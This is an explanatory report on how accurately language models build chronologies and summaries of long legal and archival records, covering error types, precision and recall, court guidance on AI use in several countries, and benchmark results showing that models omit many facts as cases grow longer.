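# How faithful are model-built timelines and summaries of long evidentiary records?

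## What are these timelines and summaries, and what counts as an error in one?

An evidentiary record is all the documents, transcripts and exhibits from which a court or an investigator has to establish the facts. A timeline, or chronology, lists the events in a matter in order, with dates and ideally a pointer from each entry to the document behind it. A summary describes the same events in prose. Lawyers, judges, investigators and officials make both so that nobody has to reread thousands of pages each time a question comes up, and they now often have a large language model draft them. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is software that generates text from a user's instructions and any documents the user supplies. People who work from a timeline use it in place of the record, at least until a dispute requires them to check the original documents.

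### What a long record looks like

A single US civil rights lawsuit can hold dozens of documents and more than 100,000 tokens (the word pieces that models process), and some exceed a million, according to *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026). One closed case from 2025 has 14 documents that total about the length of five novels. Legal experts summarize such cases for the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public website. Each summary takes them one to four hours, with more work whenever there are new developments in the case.

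Much of the testimony in a US lawsuit arrives as deposition transcripts, verbatim records of witnesses being questioned under oath before trial. Legal teams summarise them to judge early on how strong a case is. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) uses nine public transcripts that average about 3,760 lines. The question-and-answer format makes them hard to summarise because a fact may be split between a lawyer's question and a "yes" four lines later, and the witness may retract it an hour after that.

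Commercial products now also build timelines from the emails and office files that the parties in a case hand over to each other. Relativity's *Creating a fact chronology*, a help page for the company's litigation software, describes one that takes up to 5,000 documents per job. The lawyer enters an overview of the dispute, the people, the issues and what the client is trying to prove, and the product returns a list of dated facts with citations.

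Some archives are even larger. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) studied part of a microfilm collection of more than 3 million pages, most of them from the years of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Historians and human rights investigators use the collection to reconstruct what the state did and to whom.

### How software builds a timeline

The simplest method is to paste the documents into a model and ask for a timeline or summary. Other systems divide the work. *LexChronos* (Tummepalli and Anish, 2026) used one small model to extract dated events from Indian Supreme Court judgments and another to score the list for dates, order and repetition and send it back for revision. Its tests used only invented judgments, which other models had written around a ready-made list of events, so its good scores may not carry over to real files. *TimelineAgent* (Min,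 Bao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into more steps to build timelines from many news articles. Whether the steps run separately or within one answer, they are much the same, and each can introduce its own kind of error.

Before any of this, software has to turn scanned paper records into text. Older programs do it character by character, and their mistakes tend to be obvious. Vision-language models, which take in an image and generate text, misread fewer characters, but their mistakes read more naturally. Gardella and colleagues ran both kinds on 175 pages. The best model got 1.72% of the characters wrong on the median page, but its mean was 11.17% because it failed badly on some pages. Models skipped passages, added names to clearly legible lists, and swapped one person or country for another. Names and dates are most at risk, since the surrounding words give little clue to them.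 In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) scrambled the letters of some words on clean pages. olmOCR-2-7B silently restored the normal spelling of 59% of them, while Gemini-3-Flash restored none. Checking the timeline against the extracted text later will miss these errors, because the text is already wrong.

The text must then fit in the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. If the record is longer, the software must split it or discard part of it. Splitting can make the model miss an event whose date is in one piece and whose description is in another. To fit long cases into smaller windows, Dou and colleagues trimmed the end of every document, which is usually where a court order gives the ruling. Relativity rejects any document that reaches 120,000 tokens together with the lawyer's instructions. It emails a notice to the person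 who started the job, and at first only that person can open the list of failed documents, so a colleague who uses the finished timeline may never learn of them.

Extraction means identifying what happened from the text. Plans, denials and conditions read much like events, so a system needs rules for them. Min and colleagues drop events that depend on an "if", but in timelines about a person or company they keep events that a writer announces with "will". That is sensible enough for news, but in a lawsuit the same rule could make a plan in a March email appear in the timeline as something that happened. Limits on output also cause omissions. Relativity's product creates at most nine facts per document, so it misses at least eleven events in a single run on a long report with twenty relevant ones.

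Documents often date events indirectly, with phrases such as "this week" or "within 30 days of the effective date". Software has to work out the calendar date from a reference point, and a wrong reference point yields a wrong date that looks exact. Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026), in *Time as Structure*, found that a widely used date-reading program, using one default reference date for a whole collection of contracts, produced a 2020 date from a 1984 contract. People also make mistakes with these phrases. In an article dated 2 May 2025, a journalist wrote that a bill had received its second reading in the House of Commons "this week". The annotators who prepared the answer key for Min and colleagues dated the reading to May 2025, but 2 May was a Friday and three working days of that week fell in April, so the reading may have taken place in April.

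The same meeting may appear in an email, in the minutes and in a deposition, and a usable timeline should list it once. But two reports that use the same verb may describe different events. In an example from Min and colleagues, Steve Jobs "announced" an operating system on 23 October 2010 and his medical leave on 17 January 2011. If software merges two different events, one disappears from the timeline, and some of its details may end up attached to the other. If it fails to merge two reports of the same payment, one payment can look like two. Relativity's product hides facts it classes as duplicates from the default view. It also builds "constructed" facts from several documents and leaves their citation fields blank, so a lawyer who wants the supporting passages has to open the linked facts.

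Sorting events is easy once the dates are right. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models Chinese court cases and asked them to put four events from each in order, and GPT-5.4 got the order right 98.4% of the time. Misplaced entries in a real timeline are therefore probably due more to wrong or missing dates than to bad sorting.

Selection is harder, because it depends on what somebody thinks the case is about. Relativity's product uses the lawyer's account of the dispute to score each fact's importance from 0 to 4 and label it helpful or harmful. An event may never appear if it bears on an issue that the lawyer's account leaves out.

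The model then writes the entry, and its wording can change how strongly a claim is stated. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report in which the doctor offered lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding. A model's paraphrase gave lung disease as the explanation.

The last element is the citation, which can point to a real passage that supports only part of the entry. Farzi and colleagues describe a summary that mentioned a "life insurance policy" worth $10 million. The witness had confirmed the $10 million, but nothing in the cited lines concerned life insurance.

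### Faithful, complete, true

An output is faithful to the extent that the record supports everything in it, whether or not the record is true. It is complete to the extent that it contains the record's material facts, meaning those that could matter to the outcome. It is true to the extent that it matches what actually happened. An output can have any one of these properties without the other two.

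Take a record of two pages. On one, a warehouse clerk logged a shipment as leaving on 2 March. On the other, dated 12 March, the buyer complained by email that the goods had arrived damaged. The clerk had the wrong day, and the goods really left on 4 March, though no document shows it. The supplier never offered a refund. Here are three possible timelines:

| Timeline | Faithful? | Complete? | True? |
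|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March: goods leave the warehouse. | Yes | No | No |
| 4 March: goods leave the warehouse. | No | No | Yes |
| 2 March: goods leave the warehouse. 12 March: buyer complains of damage. 15 March: supplier offers a refund. | No | Yes | No |

Summarisation researchers have for years distinguished faithfulness to the source from truth. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that added the year 2016 to its summary of an article about a London mayoral election. The year was correct but did not appear in the article. Under the definition in *FaithBench* (2024), if the source says water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is a hallucination, the usual term for unsupported model output. The scoring rules in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) likewise mark down a summary that corrects or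 weakens a false claim in its source.

Maynez and colleagues accepted true additions that improved a summary. That standard suits a news digest but not evidence, because whether the clerk logged the wrong day is a question for the court, and an unmarked correction in a timeline hides a discrepancy that one of the parties may want to argue about.

### Four kinds of error

An omission is a material fact in the record that the output leaves out, such as the buyer's complaint when it is missing from a timeline of the shipment. Date conflation means giving an event a date that belongs to something else. The entry "12 March: goods arrive damaged" does this, because 12 March is the date of the email and the goods arrived earlier. A fabrication is a statement that nothing in the record supports, such as the one about the refund.

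Distortion is a subtler error, in which an entry has a basis in the record but changes its force by dropping a hedge or presenting an allegation as fact. Belem and colleagues contrast "she might have committed fraud" with "she definitely committed fraud". *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) notes that a rewrite can keep a claim but drop who made it, how sure they were, and when it held. Who made the claim matters a great deal in a lawsuit. Before the court has ruled, "the buyer alleges that the supplier packed the goods badly" belongs in a neutral chronology, but "the supplier packed the goods badly" does not.

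Other lists are more detailed. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) sorts errors in summaries of financial texts into ten types, including temporal confusion, detail fabrication, merged claims and omitted qualifiers. This report counts an omitted qualifier as a distortion. All ten types describe faults in what a summary contains, not facts it leaves out altogether, so a checker built on the list could pass a summary that was missing half the case.

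### Counting the errors

Precision and recall measure most of these errors. Precision is the share of the system's output that is correct, and recall is the share of what it should have returned that it did return.

Suppose a record holds 50 material events, and the timeline has 45 entries. Of those, 40 are correct, 3 are real events with wrong dates, and 2 have no support in the record. Precision is 40/45, or 89%. Recall is 40/50, or 80%. Of the 10 events the timeline fails to record correctly, 3 have wrong dates and 7 are missing.

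A misdated event lowers both precision and recall, because it makes one of the 45 entries wrong and leaves one of the 50 events without a correct entry. Correcting those three dates would raise precision to 43/45 (96%) and recall to 43/50 (86%).

Researchers often combine the two into one number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 84%. Min and colleagues used F1 to find out which step of timeline building causes the most error. They ran their system with DeepSeek-V3, a model well behind today's best, then replaced the output of one group of steps at a time with the correct answers. For timelines about a person, company or product, F1 began at 37.9 out of 100. It rose to 42.1 with perfect merging, to 55.6 with perfect dates and to 67.6 when the system had exactly the right events to work with. The scoring is strict and the material was news, so the low starting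 score is weak evidence of how a legal product would perform. The ranking is more useful. Errors in finding and choosing events lowered F1 most, followed by errors in dating and then in merging.

The 50 in the example is hard to establish because someone has to decide which events in the record are material before anyone can compute recall. Dou and colleagues used expert-written summaries as their standard and compared the models' summaries with them on 26 kinds of information, such as filing date and remedies sought. They had to count other facts separately, because 78% of the expert summaries also contained facts that fitted none of the 26 kinds. Farzi and colleagues instead have a language model list the key facts of a transcript. This is far cheaper, but any key fact the model overlooks is also missing from the standard, which makes recall look better than it is.

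A reader who has only the timeline can't see any of the ten failures, because the 3 wrong dates look like the other dates and nothing marks where the 7 missing events should be. Checking every citation against the record should expose the misdated entries and the 2 unsupported ones, but it will reveal the missing events only by luck, since they have no entries to check. To find them, someone has to review the material the timeline left out, much as lawyers sample the documents that a search has set aside.

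## Why do courts treat building a timeline as a low-risk use of AI?

Courts that have issued guidance on generative AI mostly allow it for timelines and summaries. They list these tasks among permitted uses, often near proofreading, and ban other uses, such as deciding cases or writing a witness's statement, but few explicitly call the tasks low-risk. None of the documents below sets out the reasons as an argument, so readers have to infer them from the wording.

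### What the guidance permits

In February 2025, five American judges and a lawyer who is also a computer science professor published guidelines for US judges and their staff. Under *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), judges may use generative AI to search and summarise depositions, exhibits and pleadings, and to create timelines of relevant events. Both uses appear in one unranked list with legal research, routine orders and court calendars. For every use on the list, a person must verify the output, because no tool the group knew of had fully solved hallucination. The guidelines are not binding, and the six wrote them as members of an American Bar Association working group, speaking only for themselves.

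Australian courts have been more specific. The Supreme Court of Victoria's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers*, dated 14 May 2026, forbids judges to use generative AI for decision-making but permits "supportive" uses, including summaries and chronologies made from case materials. It warns that these do not replace reading or hearing the evidence, or finding the facts. Judges and staff may use only court-approved tools for case work.

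New South Wales reversed its position on chronologies before its rule took effect. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note and Judicial Guidelines* (2024) reproduces the first version of a Supreme Court practice note, SC Gen 23, issued on 21 November 2024. Under that version, software that "generates chronologies from original source documents" did not count as generative AI, and neither did spell-checkers. The note's other rules, including a flat ban on entering subpoenaed or suppressed material into an AI program, therefore did not apply to chronology software. The consultancy KordaMentha questioned the exemption because such software can create the same accuracy and confidentiality risks as any other use of generative AI.

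The Supreme Court of New South Wales dropped the exemption on 28 January 2025, six days before its note came into force. The amended note, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), lets lawyers and unrepresented parties use AI to generate chronologies and summarise documents and transcripts. They may enter restricted material only if it stays inside a controlled platform, is used only for that case and is not used to train any model. AI may not generate material that a party tenders in evidence or uses in cross-examination. On a plain reading, a lawyer may therefore use an AI chronology to plan questions but may not put it to the witness.

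The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *AI Practice Note* (2025), which announced these changes, described the edit to the definition as a minor clarification. In practice, the edit affected confidentiality. For accuracy, the note requires anyone who used AI to prepare written submissions to verify the references to law and evidence, and not solely with another AI tool. It has no equivalent rule for a chronology that never leaves the lawyer's office, which is subject only to the lawyer's general professional duties.

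Judges in New South Wales have less freedom to use AI. Under their November 2024 guidelines, they are not to use generative AI for "the assessment or analysis of evidence" before giving reasons for judgment. The guidelines do not mention chronologies, so whether a judge may have one made depends on whether making it counts as analysis. Judges in Victoria do not face this uncertainty. *‘Lack of uniformity’* (Neilson, 2026) reported a Federal Court judge's view that members of Australian courts and tribunals differ in how well they understand the technology, its uses and its risks.

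The New South Wales note has since come under review, and the state's Chief Justice invited submissions in November 2025 (Bell, 2025, *Use of Generative AI*). In a February 2026 speech, *The year that was*, Bell (2026) said he expected the note to stay "broadly unchanged" and an update to appear in March. But *Artificial Intelligence* (UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, 2026), a list of Australian court guidance current to 9 June 2026, still marked the note as under review.

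### Where the risk tiers put it

The phrase "low risk" comes mainly from the United States. The National Center for State Courts' *AI and the Courts* (2024) advised courts to start with a few simple "low risk" tasks, such as summarising long documents. It limited this advice to public information, for instance in civil cases, and asked for a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes an active part in the work.

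A year later, the center's joint consortium with Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, sorted court uses of AI into four tiers of risk. *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts, 2025) rates retrieving data from routine court filings as minimal risk, which requires only a "human on the loop", someone who supervises from a distance. It rates legal research and drafting an opinion as moderate risk, uses that may affect a person's rights as high risk, and automated decisions about matters such as prison or housing as unacceptable.

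The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts revised its risk tiers in August 2025 and added reasons for them. Its *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) describes minimal-risk outputs as administrative or organisational and "easily verifiable by a human with general oversight". Moderate-risk outputs feed directly into professional work and have to be factually accurate, but their errors are "typically discoverable and rectifiable" by a diligent person. The revision moved drafting a substantive opinion up to high risk.

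Neither version mentions a timeline of the evidence. A list of filing dates taken from the docket, the court's own log of a case, is clearly minimal risk. A chronology of who knew what before an accident fits the description of moderate risk better, since lawyers would work from it directly and need it to be accurate. It could even reach the top tier, where the consortium puts any use in which an AI's first draft or assessment might improperly influence a final decision, "even if subconsciously". Thomson Reuters points out that the same tool can move between tiers as its use changes.

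Singapore's arrangement leaves a similar gap. The Blavatnik School of Government's overview of AI in Singapore's criminal proceedings (2026) describes two levels of oversight: active review for high-risk tasks such as court submissions, and supervisory monitoring for operational tasks such as scheduling. Singapore's courts also use AI to summarise case documents, a task that does not closely resemble either example. According to Mothership's *Making small claims at S'pore State Courts* (2025), people with a case before the Small Claims Tribunals have had a generative tool since December 2025 that summarises the key issues, arguments and evidence for them. Many of these people have no lawyer to check the summaries.

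The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes as high-risk any system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law. It exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or a task that prepares for an assessment. The Act's preamble lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and indexing and searching files as examples of preparatory ones. Software that puts the date of every document into a table seems to qualify. The exemption is a much weaker fit for software that selects the material events, because selecting them comes close to interpreting the facts. A law firm's own chronology tool falls outside this high-risk category, which covers only tools meant for courts and similar bodies that settle disputes.

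### How many judges do it

Few American federal judges report using AI to build timelines. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of 1,738 judges and received 112 responses in December 2025. Of the 110 who answered the question about uses, 30.0% used AI for legal research and 15.5% to review documents. Fewer than 10%, so ten judges at most, chose the separate option for preparing "case timelines or chronologies". Fewer than 10% used AI for summarising. About half said they did not use AI in their work.

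These figures are uncertain because judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more or less likely to reply, and some who ask a chatbot for the order of events may have selected only "review documents". Judges also reported slightly more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and some did not know what their staff did. A law clerk could use AI to build a timeline and give it to a judge without either of them thinking of it as judicial use of AI. About a quarter of the judges had no official AI policy for their staff, and 45.5% said their court had offered no AI training.

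The National Center for State Courts also interviewed 13 state and federal judges who were early users of the technology. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that some used it to summarise long filings, and that nearly all had worries about invented cases, privacy, and a flood of filings from people without lawyers.

### The case for calling it low-risk

The argument for treating timelines as low-risk rests on four premises: extracting events from documents needs no judgement, mistakes in the result are easy to see, a person checks it, and the timeline is only preparatory, so a mistake that slips through decides nothing. None of these premises requires models to make few mistakes, which is why Dixon and colleagues could approve timelines while warning in the same document that every tool they knew of still hallucinated.

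The consortium relies on the first premise when it puts retrieving data from routine filings in its lowest tier. The premise holds for much of any chronology. A complaint is stamped with its filing date, and two competent clerks would copy the same date. Where judgement is needed, the lawyer can supply it beforehand by telling the software what the dispute is about, as Relativity's product requires.

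But that account is hard to apply to thousands of documents. In a dispute over a dismissal, whether a friendly lunch between the manager and a rival applicant counts as an event depends on whether the case turns out to be about favouritism, and nobody may know that yet when the software builds the timeline. Wording takes judgement too, since calling a conversation a "warning" favours one side. Finding and choosing events was also the costliest step for Min and colleagues.

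A fair test of whether extracting events is clerical work would be to have several experienced lawyers each build a timeline alone, from the same record and the same account of the dispute, and count how many events they share. If nearly all of them pick the same events, the work is close to clerical. If they don't, a model's selection is one contestable view among several, and checking it takes more than comparing it with the record.

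The second premise is that errors are easy to see, and the consortium's August tiers depend on it in two ways. Errors are easier to find in a timeline than in most AI output, because each entry makes one small, definite claim that a reader can check against its citation in a minute. Litigation adds another safeguard, because the other side has the same documents and a strong incentive to point out a wrong date.

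An opponent can only check the timelines they see, and neither party sees one that a judge's clerk makes in chambers. Dixon and colleagues raise this concern about AI generally, warning that the judge risks relying on information and influences that the parties have had no chance to rebut.

A wrong date can look ordinary, so a reader would have little reason to suspect it without opening the original. McCullough Robertson's *Gen AI practice notes amended following consultation with legal profession* (2025), a law firm's summary of the New South Wales changes, gives their commencement date as 12 February 2025, while the Supreme Court's own note gives 3 February. The firm was also summarising a parallel note from the Land and Environment Court, so 12 February may be that court's date.

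The mistakes that courts have in mind are mostly fabrications. The New South Wales note illustrates hallucination with false citations and fabricated references. One judge in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues recalled a clerk's test in which ten of the eleven cases that an AI cited did not exist. By early 2026, Bell noted, a public database listed some 55 Australian cases involving fabricated or non-existent references, citations and quotations. Courts find these errors because anyone can look up a case, but no database would record an email missing from a chronology. The New South Wales note warns about incomplete data in the sources behind a model, but not about a model skipping part of the documents it is given. The premise that errors are easy to see holds for readers who follow the citations if models mostly invent things, but it fails if models mostly leave things out. Counting each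 kind of error on long records would show which is more common.

### Checking, and what a mistake can do

These courts and working groups all assign the checking to people, though they ask for different amounts of it. The best argument for this is that legal work already runs this way. Partners rely on chronologies made by junior lawyers, and judges rely on memos from their clerks, without rereading every page. Those chronologies also contain mistakes, and it would be odd to demand perfection from software when nobody demands it from junior lawyers.

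The guidance is vague about what the person checking a timeline should do. Suppose a 5,000-page record yields a timeline of 60 entries. Opening every citation takes three hours at three minutes each, while reading the whole record takes 83 hours at a minute a page. Only the full reading can be relied on to find what the timeline omits, and it uses up most of the time the software saved. A checker on the consortium's lightest setting, "general oversight", will do neither. Dixon and colleagues warn of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer without validating it, and the consortium warns that polished, authoritative prose encourages it. Among these documents, the New South Wales judges' guidelines come closest to asking for a check for omissions, since they tell judges to check AI research for completeness as well as accuracy, but they do not explain how.

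An experiment could measure how well lawyers check timelines. Researchers would plant wrong dates in otherwise sound model-built timelines and remove material events, then give them to lawyers with the record and a realistic amount of time, and count the errors the lawyers catch. A second group should check human-made timelines with the same faults, because the comparison with a tired associate supports using the software only if people check both kinds of timeline equally well.

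Even if the other safeguards fail, the timeline is only preparatory, which is the premise Victoria relies on most. A judge who reads and hears the evidence, as the Victorian guidelines insist, will still see an email that the timeline omitted, and the party it helps will make sure of that. Judges have always worked from chronologies written by the parties, which are openly partisan, so a neutral one with gaps might well be an improvement.

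A timeline can still do harm because people use it to decide what to read. A lawyer with 5,000 pages and a hearing in a few days will open the documents behind the entries and skip most of the others, and may settle a claim on that basis before any judge sees the evidence. If the timeline omits an email, the party it would help can raise it only if its own lawyers know it exists, and they may have used the same kind of software. Paragraphs from a chronology can also end up in a draft order's statement of facts, and by then it is hard to tell who read the underlying page. The consortium acknowledges the general problem in its top tier, where it is concerned about first drafts that sway a decision without anyone noticing.

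To find out how much this matters, researchers could give judges or lawyers the same full record, along with a timeline that is complete for half of them and omits a few important events for the other half. If both groups reach the same findings, readers are using the record to correct the timeline. If the second group misses the omitted events, even though the documents are in the file, then calling the timeline preparatory offers little protection. A log of which documents each person opened would help explain the result.

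## How much do model summaries of long cases leave out?

In a 2026 test by Dou and colleagues, the best models of 2025 left out about half of the facts in the human-written summaries of the longest US civil rights cases. The test compared 12 models' summaries of 100 cases with summaries by legal experts. The figure needs some care, because it measures agreement with one human summary and the models had been asked to be brief.

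### The cases and the human summaries

Both come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, whose writers are lawyers and trained law students. *Multi-LexSum* (Shen, Lo and colleagues, 2022) describes how they work. A writer starts from the docket, picks out the documents that record major events (eight on average) and attaches them to the case's page. The writer then drafts the summary using a checklist of facts. A more experienced colleague reviews it, and updates can follow for decades.

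Writers post only the documents they pick, so the models probably received files with most of the routine filings already removed. A lawyer who uploads 5,000 pages of unsorted email gives a model a harder job.

The 100 cases are split by length into five groups of 20, at about 32,000, 64,000, 128,000, 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Dou and colleagues chose mostly cases filed in 2025, so that the published summaries were unlikely to be in the models' training data. In the longest group, however, 14 of the 20 cases are older, because a lawsuit usually takes about a year and a half to build up a record that long. More than half of the 100 cases concern immigration or the powers of a president or governor. The files are complaints, motions and orders, with little of the raw evidence that a factual chronology draws on.

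The Clearinghouse has also tried AI summaries itself, in a six-month project with Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records. Whiston (2025) wrote in *Opening Doors with AI* that the tests had proved such tools can "responsibly scale", but gave no error rates.

### Scoring a summary against a checklist

The 26-item checklist comes from the legal part of *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a set of long writing tasks for models. A legal researcher helped with its case summaries. The items run from the filing date, the parties and the judge to rulings, appeals, settlement terms and the facts behind the claims. Dou and colleagues put all 26 definitions in the prompt, so no model had to guess what the graders would look for.

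One language model lists what the human summary and the model's summary each give for every item, and another compares the lists. For an item with a single value, such as the filing date, a match earns 1, a partial match 0.5 and a mismatch 0. Most items have several values and are scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the human summary names five remedies that the plaintiffs want and the model's summary names four, with three in common, recall is 3/5, precision is 3/4 and the item scores 67%. Dou and colleagues ignore any item that neither summary mentions. The original method counted these as correct, which inflated scores.

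To validate the grader, four American undergraduates spent 150 hours doing parts of its job by hand, including marking up 40 long human summaries. Where three of them worked on the same summary, their lists agreed with each other at 83.6 out of 100. GPT-oss 20B, which did the extraction in the main test, agreed with the students' lists at only 64.4. The best model, GPT-5, reached 68.2, but that score is probably too high because the students made their lists by correcting GPT-5's. So a flawless summary worded differently from the human one would still score well below 100. The recall figures below are better evidence of how models compare, and of how recall changes with length, than of the exact share of facts lost.

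Precision in this test is the share of the model's facts that also appear in the human summary. A true fact that the human writer left out lowers it as much as an invented one, so a precision of 68% does not mean that the model made up the other 32%.

### What happens as the case gets longer

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall checklist score. Its recall fell from 63.6% on the shortest cases to 47.9% on the longest, while its precision rose from 63.4% to 68.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, had the highest overall recall.

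| Case length (tokens) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: recall | Gemini 2.5 Pro: words | Gemini 2.5 Flash: recall | Gemini 2.5 Flash: words | Human summary: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 63.6% | 405 | 64.6% | 543 | 470 |
| 64,000 | 58.4% | 426 | 62.6% | 558 | 745 |
| 128,000 | 57.6% | 475 | 63.8% | 564 | 745 |
| 256,000 | 49.4% | 515 | 55.0% | 592 | 1,126 |
| 512,000 | 47.9% | 560 | 50.7% | 536 | 1,339 |

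Recall in the table falls when the human summaries get longer, not simply when the record does. When the record grows from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, the human summaries still average 745 words and recall barely changes. At 256,000 tokens, the human summaries grow by half and recall drops by more than eight points for both models. With only 20 cases in each group, differences of a point or two may be chance, but the large drop is probably real. Bigger cases have more events worth reporting, but the models kept writing roughly the same amount.

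Recall also fell for the other models. The four other commercial ones were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Both Claude models fell from over 62% recall on the shortest cases to 41.9% on the longest. The six open models, whose weights anyone can download, were GPT-oss 20B, three sizes of Qwen3 and two of Gemma3. The weakest open model, Gemma3 27B, fell from 50.2% to 24.1% and wrote about 270 words for every case.

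Truncation explains some of the drop in recall. The Claude models could take in 200,000 tokens and most of the open models about 130,000, so they never saw the ends of the documents in the longest cases. But recall also fell for the two Gemini models and GPT-4.1, which had context windows of a million tokens, enough to fit every case in full. GPT-4.1's recall fell from 57.5% to 39.8%.

### Is a short summary an error or a choice?

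Dou and colleagues told the models three times not to make the summary too long. The Clearinghouse's writers typically give each major event or outcome its own paragraph, so their summaries are longer for cases with more events or outcomes. A model that follows its instructions on a case with a dozen major events has to drop some of them. Much of the missing half may therefore reflect the prompt, and a user might recover it by asking for a longer summary.

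GPT-5's results count against that view. It mostly did not follow the request for brevity and wrote 960 words on the shortest cases, twice the human length, yet its recall was 62.6%, a point below Gemini 2.5 Pro's with 405 words. On the longest cases, GPT-5 wrote 840 words and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 536, and both had recall of 50.7%. GPT-5 used the extra words on material that the human writers had left out. Dou and colleagues also found almost no correlation between length and overall score among the commercial models (−0.11). That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the overall score penalizes a summary for extra material and for not reading like the human one, and both penalties fall on long summaries.

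The direct test would ask one model to summarize the same cases in 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words. If recall on the longest cases rose to the level of the shortest, the omissions would be mostly due to the length instructions. Dou and colleagues did not run this test, and comparing different models can't settle whether the instructions are the cause.

Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, came closer, because they gave each model the human summary's word count and asked for the same length. They used 1,049 Canadian legal opinions averaging about 4,400 words, far shorter than any case in Dou and colleagues' set. Annotators had marked the sentences in which a judge states an issue, a reason or a conclusion. GPT-4o split the important ones into small facts, and an LLM judge (a model prompted to grade another model's output) labelled each fact as covered, missing or wrong.

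Even when their summaries were as long as the human ones, the models missed between 28% and 56% of those facts, depending on the model and the judge. They got only 2% to 6% wrong. The eight models were small open ones from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and were already weak by 2025 standards. The larger ones mostly did better, so these percentages are weak evidence of how a leading commercial model would do. The judge's scores are also rough, since they correlated with those of two legal experts at about 0.6. Still, asking a model for a summary of a certain length does not ensure that it includes the right facts.

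Asking models to focus on the key arguments did not reliably help either. When Elaraby and Litman tried this with four of the models, coverage rose from 67.6% to 70.3% for one Qwen model but fell from 45.1% to 42.6% for the smallest Llama model.

An omission does the same damage to someone relying on the summary whether the model overlooked the fact or cut it to save space, but the reason matters to whoever writes the prompt.

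### Which facts go missing

Models do best on facts that every case has and that take a single value. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 for the filing date, 0.83 for whether the case was a class action and 0.80 for the judge's name. The top five models scored around 0.4 to 0.5 on court rulings, court-ordered terms and the underlying facts, where one case has many values spread across many documents. They scored lowest, below 0.2, on related cases and settlements. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on three of the settlement items.

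The settlement scores rest on few cases, since most lawsuits filed in 2025 had not settled by the time of the test. The checklist's categories may also lower the scores, because they separate a settlement from an agreement that the court has entered as an order. If the two summaries worded the same deal differently and the grader filed it under a different category for each, both items would count as misses even though both summaries reported the deal.

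Many models also left out the names of people and organisations. In one case they omitted the names of the companies being sued, and in others even the name of the US president. Missing names are easy to overlook in prose, but they are a serious problem in a chronology because disputes are often about who did something.

Elaraby and Litman found that model summaries of single judgments covered the judge's conclusions better than the issues or the reasons, even after the researchers controlled for each passage's length and position.

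Models and people agreed little on which facts to include beyond the 26-item checklist. Human summaries devoted about 11% of their text to such facts. When Dou and colleagues compared these with the models' own extra facts, no model scored above 20 out of 100. This is partly because the prompt listed only the 26 items. The low scores also suggest how much of a summary depends on somebody's judgement of what is interesting. An evidence timeline has no standard checklist, so it would depend on that judgement throughout.

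### Reading everything, or reading selectively

Dou and colleagues also had models fill in the checklist directly from the documents, with no summary and no word limit. They compared three methods on the 40 cases whose human summaries the students had marked up. In the first, GPT-4.1 reread the whole record for each of the 26 items. In the second, Qwen3 30B-A3B, a small open model, read the record in pieces of 16,000 tokens and updated its answers as it went. In the third, the same Qwen3 model worked as an agent, repeatedly choosing whether to list the documents, search them for a phrase, read a passage of up to 10,000 tokens, or record a finding with its supporting text.

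The agent used 2.8 million tokens per case, 36% fewer than GPT-4.1 and 59% fewer than the piece-by-piece method. It scored 43.5, against 46.9 for GPT-4.1 and 38.8 for the piece-by-piece method. It reached that score only when 26 separate agents each looked for one item; a single agent looking for the whole list did worse. Some of the 3.4-point gap with GPT-4.1 must come from the agent's weaker model.

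Those scores mix omissions with additions, and the counts behind them give a different ranking on omissions alone. Across the 40 cases, the human summaries supplied an answer for 651 checklist items:

| Method | Items left blank, of the 651 that the human summary answered | Items answered, of the 389 that the human summary left blank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, whole record | 49 (7.5%) | 107 |
| Qwen3 agent, selective reading | 39 (6.0%) | 102 |
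| Qwen3, piece by piece | 15 (2.3%) | 188 |

The method with the worst overall score left the fewest items blank. It read every page and seldom discarded anything, so its mistakes stayed in the list to the end. A lawyer who fears missing something might still prefer it and delete the extra entries by hand. The counts cover only items that a method left completely blank, so a method that found one of six rulings still counts as having answered.

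Without a word limit, the models rarely missed a whole category, but their answers still matched the human ones poorly, so brevity can't fully explain the mismatch.

### Is the human summary complete?

For some of the 389 items that the human summaries left blank, there was something to report. One checklist item, "type of counsel", applies to every lawsuit, even when the plaintiffs represent themselves. In 9 of the 40 cases, the human summary omitted it and all three methods filled it in.

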